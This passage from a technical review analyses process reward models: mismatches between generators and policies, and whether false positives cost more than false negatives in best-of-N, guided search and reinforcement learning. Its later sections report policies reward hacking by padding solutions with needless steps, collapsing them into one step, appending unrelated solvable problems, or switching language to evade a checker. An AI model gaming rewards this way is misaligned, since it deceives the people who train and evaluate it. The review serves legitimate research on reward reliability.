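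In one study, the PRM tended to select solutions with similar underlying patterns. The researchers compared answers by how strongly they activated a reference model's weights. The similarity between mathematics and code answers rose from 26.75 on their scale before selection to 30.95 after selection in both subjects. In one example, a passage that rethinks earlier work received a higher score. Favoring such passages could reflect a preference for style, but correct answers may also resemble each other. Comparing the selected answers with randomly chosen correct ones would help distinguish these explanations.

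### What changes along with the author

In most of these comparisons, changing the generator also changes the completer and the share of incorrect steps, and may make the labels more reliable. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B both wrote and completed the solutions in its half of Hu and colleagues' data. As the stronger model, it probably produced fewer failed continuations. Any of these differences could explain the lower accuracy with its data.

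A cleaner experiment would train one PRM on steps from each of two generators, then test both PRMs with each generator as the policy. The two training sets would have the same problems, number of labels and share of incorrect steps, and the same people or the same judge would label all the steps. If the matching argument is right, each PRM should do better with its own generator. A third PRM, trained on half of each set, would show whether mixing the data makes the PRM worse for either policy.

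Later work has mostly tried to reduce the effects of the mismatch. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, attribute part of the problem to differences in reasoning patterns between models of different types and sizes. Their PRM retrieves similar questions and steps as examples before it scores a new step. *FunPRM* (2026), a PRM for code, trains on solutions from several organizations' models to cover different coding styles. A single model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, generates the continuations for the initial labels, which removes differences between completers. However, the models that wrote the solutions can still have different error rates, so knowing which model wrote a solution may still help predict the label.

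### When the policy changes during training

Hu and colleagues accept that more varied generators would help a PRM to judge other models. They didn't add any because developers usually want to improve one particular policy. This reasoning is sound for best-of-N or guided search with a fixed policy, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, so data that matched it at the start gradually stop matching.

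*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example with models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The researchers trained a PRM on 10,000 of the initial policy's attempts, then trained the policy to get higher scores from it. The process reward on validation tasks kept rising, while the success rate peaked and then fell. They attribute this to the policy moving too far from the attempts used to train the PRM.

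When several PRMs were trained on different parts of the data, the scores from all of them kept rising. The parts came from the same collection of attempts, so the PRMs probably had the same gaps. Collecting new attempts from the updated policy and retraining the PRM addresses this more directly, but it requires new labels in every round.

Staleness is a reason to update the data, but not by itself a reason to add a weaker model's mistakes. As a policy improves in training, it makes fewer of the simple errors that a weaker model makes. Solutions from a stronger model or from later versions of the policy are more likely to resemble what the PRM will judge next. Even those solutions may not include the mistakes that the policy makes only because the current PRM rewards them.

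## Whether overrating wrong steps costs more than underrating correct ones

A PRM trained mostly on correct steps tends to accept errors, while one trained on many incorrect steps tends to reject correct ones. The right number of incorrect steps to train on therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting errors is worse, because it permanently limits the accuracy of best-of-N, whereas rejecting correct reasoning only delays success. Their theorem covers two special cases, and outside them both mistakes lower the limit on accuracy.

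### The limit on best-of-N

Suppose a reward model accepts or rejects each solution as a whole, with a false positive rate of A and a false negative rate of B. The policy generates N independent solutions to a problem, each correct with probability p. Best-of-N picks at random among the accepted solutions, or among all N if the reward model rejects every one.

The reward model accepts any given solution with probability

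$$q=p(1-B)+(1-p)A$$

The first term comes from correct solutions, so an accepted solution is correct with probability $p(1-B)/q$. A rejected solution is correct with probability $pB/(1-q)$. The reward model rejects all N solutions with probability $(1-q)^N$, which gives an overall accuracy of

$$P_N=\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]\frac{p(1-B)}{q}+(1-q)^N\,\frac{pB}{1-q}$$

As N grows, $(1-q)^N$ shrinks to zero and the accuracy tends to

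$$\frac{p(1-B)}{p(1-B)+(1-p)A}$$

In one case of the theorem, B = 0, and this limit is below 1 whenever A is above 0. For example, with p = 0.5 and A = 0.2, no amount of sampling raises accuracy above 83%. In the other case, A = 0, and the limit is 1 for any B below 1.

Even in the second case, the delay can be substantial. At p = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct solutions raises the number needed for a 99% chance of success from 44 to 90. With only 44, accuracy is about 90%, so the delay also lowers accuracy when the number of solutions is fixed.

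False positives do the most damage on hard problems. With A = 0.2 and B = 0, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the limit from 83% to 21%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes this effect for programs checked with unit tests. Easy tasks are solved in a few attempts, and on the harder ones that remain, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. When the researchers added a penalty for submitting a wrong program, the benefit of further attempts soon shrank and eventually turned negative.

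### Why false negatives lower the limit too

The claim that false negatives merely cause delay holds only when A = 0. With p = 0.5 and A = 0.2, raising B from 0 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 83% to 71%. Doubling A to 0.4 while B stays at 0 has the same effect, because rejecting half of the correct solutions and accepting twice as many wrong ones both double the ratio of wrong to correct accepted solutions.

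For a given p, the limit depends on the error rates only through the ratio A/(1−B). Iyengar (2026) derives the general limit with both error rates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and uses this ratio to work out when a majority vote among repeated judgements helps. Suppose voting raises the share of correct solutions accepted from 90% to 99%, and the share of wrong ones from 30% to 36%. The false negative rate falls by nine points, but the limit at p = 0.5 falls from 75% to 73%, because the share of wrong solutions accepted grew by 20% and the share of correct ones by only 10%. Iyengar found that real language-model judges behaved this way on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

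Raising the false positive rate A by one point still lowers the limit more than raising the false negative rate B by one point, by a factor of (1−B)/A. This factor exceeds 1 for any reward model that accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. It is 16 at A = 5% and B = 20%, but only 1.4 at the rates Agrawal and colleagues measured for Qwen-PRM-7B (A = 69.34%, B = 4.27%). The asymmetry is therefore weakest for lenient PRMs, the ones Agrawal and colleagues most want to correct.

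Agrawal and colleagues measured those rates on steps, while the theorem concerns whole solutions, so combining the two only illustrates the trade-off. With p = 0.5, the limit is about 0.58 for Qwen-PRM-7B and 0.65 for PRISM, their retrained version. If PRISM had reduced false positives without rejecting more correct steps, the limit would have been 0.67. Its false negative rate rose to 12.69%, and the gain would have disappeared if that rate had reached 35%.

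Step errors also accumulate over a solution. Suppose solutions have ten steps, wrong solutions contain exactly one wrong step, the PRM accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and its mistakes are independent. Qwen-PRM-7B then accepts 65% of the correct solutions and PRISM only 26%. The limits stay the same, because the extra rejections reduce correct and wrong solutions in the same proportion, but PRISM needs more solutions to approach its limit. The table applies the formula above with p = 0.5.

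| Solutions sampled | Qwen-PRM-7B | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 57% | 57% |
| 8 | 58% | 62% |
| No limit on sampling | 58% | 65% |

In this example, the stricter PRM does slightly worse when two solutions are sampled, equally well with four, and better with eight.

Judging PRMs by the limit alone would also favor one that is far too strict. Adding incorrect steps to the training data can work like raising the acceptance threshold, which usually reduces false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The limit then keeps rising until the PRM accepts almost nothing. If the PRM accepts 2% of correct solutions and 0.1% of wrong ones, the limit at p = 0.5 is 95%, but the policy must generate about 440 solutions for a 99% chance that the PRM accepts at least one.

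### Graded scores

Iyengar shows that with graded scores, as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct solutions among those at the very top of the score range. A correct solution that scores 0.4 can still be selected if the others score lower, and a wrong one that scores 0.7 does no harm if a correct one scores 0.9.

Choosing a PRM by its false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 can therefore select the worse one. Suppose half of all solutions are correct. One PRM gives its top score to 20% of the correct solutions and 1% of the wrong ones, so its limit is 95%, even if it also scores 60% of the wrong solutions above 0.5. Another gives its top score to 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, so its limit is 80%, even though it scores only 20% of the wrong solutions above 0.5.

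This favours training on difficult incorrect steps over a larger number of ordinary ones. Random rebalancing does not change this limit if it lowers all scores without changing the ranking of solutions. Training on the incorrect steps that score highest could raise the limit.

Agrawal and colleagues selected the answer with the highest summed score, so neither limit applies to their experiments. Underrating a correct solution lowers the right answer's total, and overrating a wrong solution raises a wrong answer's total. Overrating matters most when many wrong solutions reach the same answer, because otherwise their scores are spread across different answers.

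### Guided search

In guided search methods such as beam search, a false negative can affect all later sampling, because each new step extends a partial solution that the search kept. If the search drops its last correct partial solution, more sampling only extends flawed ones, unless the policy backtracks and corrects the mistake. Best-of-N draws every solution independently, so a later attempt may still succeed after the PRM rejects a correct solution.

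Suppose the policy proposes one correct step in each of ten rounds and the program drops every step the PRM rejects. At the step-level rates above, a correct solution survives all ten rounds 65% of the time with Qwen-PRM-7B and 26% with PRISM. If the policy instead proposes three correct steps per round and the PRM's mistakes are independent, PRISM's survival rate rises to 98%. False negatives therefore do the most harm on hard problems, where correct steps are rare.

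Beam search usually keeps the highest-scoring steps without applying a threshold, so it drops a correct step when enough wrong ones outscore it, whether the PRM underrated the correct step or overrated the wrong ones. PRISM's gains in guided search suggest that its ranking improved enough to outweigh its extra rejections, but they don't show that false positives do more harm there than false negatives.

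### Why reinforcement learning is different

In reinforcement learning, a mistake that the PRM overrates can become more common, because training changes the policy to raise its reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy's probability for each step is the original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here $r$ is the step's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

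Agrawal and colleagues point out that this exponential makes the policy sensitive to overrated steps. Underrating a step by the same amount reduces its weight by the same factor, but usually affects the policy less. Suppose a policy chooses equally often among five correct steps that score 0.8 and five wrong ones that score 0.2. With $\beta$ = 0.2, training raises the share of correct steps from 50% to 95%. If the PRM instead gives one of the wrong steps a score of 1, the share reaches only 63%. If it gives one of the correct steps a score of 0, the share still reaches 94%, because the policy can choose the other four. Underrating would do comparable damage only if it affected most of the correct steps.

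When errors are random, the policy can't seek them out, and the costs are closer to equal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and derives the average difference in training signal between good and bad responses:

$$\frac{1-A-B}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If A + B = 1, the policy learns nothing, and if the sum is larger, it learns the wrong behaviour. The two errors affect the numerator equally.

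The denominator can change when the false positive rate A and the false negative rate B are swapped. If only 10% of responses are correct, the signal is 0.62 with A = 0.6 and B = 0.1, but 0.89 with the rates swapped. If 90% are correct, the two values are reversed. Random false positives should therefore do more harm while the policy is mostly wrong, and random false negatives more once it is mostly right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, reports results from the same study's experiments on writing programs. With 1 − A − B fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

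Errors that the policy can trigger cause much larger differences. In one experiment in the survey, a reward that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy didn't exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time. A policy can also learn to avoid false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, the policy began to answer in Chinese.

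False negatives still do some harm. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), they are especially common when a simple rule checks mathematical answers, and they deprive the policy of training signal. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, fixing such errors raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. This harm is small compared with a collapse, but the checkers in most of these studies judged final answers rather than individual steps.

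The survey also reports that in *VeriGate*, a 2026 paper by Agrawal, Liu and Huang, a policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when a PRM supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The PRISM paper gives the same final accuracy for its policy trained with Qwen-PRM-7B, but no score before training. If both papers describe the same run, the PRISM policy, at 42.53%, also ended far below its starting accuracy. Fewer false positives would then have reduced the drop in accuracy without preventing it.

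### Needless steps and unrelated problems

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, describe how policies exploited PRM rewards in several ways. Their PRM writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. One of their reward formulas for a correctly formatted solution was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n}+0.6\,y$$

where n is the number of steps, k is the number that the PRM judged correct, and y is 1 if it accepted the whole solution and 0 otherwise. During training, the policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. In one example, a solution that had taken 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with additions spelled out as several intermediate calculations.

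If one step is wrong, lengthening a solution from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of steps judged correct from 94.7% to 97.4% and the reward by only 0.011. But GRPO divides differences in reward by the spread of the rewards, so when the PRM gives all solutions to a problem the same overall verdict, these small differences determine the whole training signal.

This exploit works even when the PRM judges every step accurately, since the extra steps can all be correct. It comes from rewarding the share of correct steps. Another formula gave each step a reward of 1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and the policy put its entire solution into one step. A correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. Adding more incorrect steps to the PRM's training data would not remove either incentive.

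PRM errors probably contributed in two other cases. One formula dropped the training signal for steps whose verdict did not match the result of the whole solution. The solutions again grew longer, and Rahman and colleagues report that the PRM judged long solutions poorly and marked few steps as incorrect. Either a surplus of "correct" labels or the length itself could make a PRM this lenient.

The other case involved clear false positives. Without strict format rules, the policy attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM scored the added solution and gave a reward of 1, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. An imbalance in step labels can't be the whole explanation, because an outcome reward model trained without any step labels was eventually exploited in the same way.

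### A rising reward and falling accuracy

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, used a PRM to train a diffusion language model, which starts with a sequence of masked tokens and fills them in over many rounds, often several at a time. The researchers inserted a step marker every 16 rounds and averaged the scores from the Mistral PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released with ER-PRM. During training on MATH, the PRM's score rose steadily while accuracy fell.

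The final comparison covers three output lengths, measured in tokens.

| Problems and training reward | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, without the PRM | 33.2% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| MATH, with the PRM | 30.8% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K, without the PRM | 72.6% | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K, with the PRM | 71.7% | 80.9% | 81.5% |

The PRM lowered accuracy on MATH at every length and had mixed results on GSM8K. Xie, Kong and colleagues interpret the rising score as reward hacking. That is plausible, but the PRM was also scoring text unlike its training data. The steps in that data were ordered passages of reasoning, whereas these markers followed the rounds of generation. This input often caused the PRM to return no valid number, and the researchers replaced those scores with zero, which added further noise to the reward.

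Neither study varied the share of incorrect steps in the PRM's training data, so neither traces its result to label imbalance. Testing that explanation would require training the same policy with two PRMs that differ only in this share. If balancing shifted all the scores by the same amount, a wrong step that outscored the correct alternatives would still outscore them, and the policy could exploit the same mistake.
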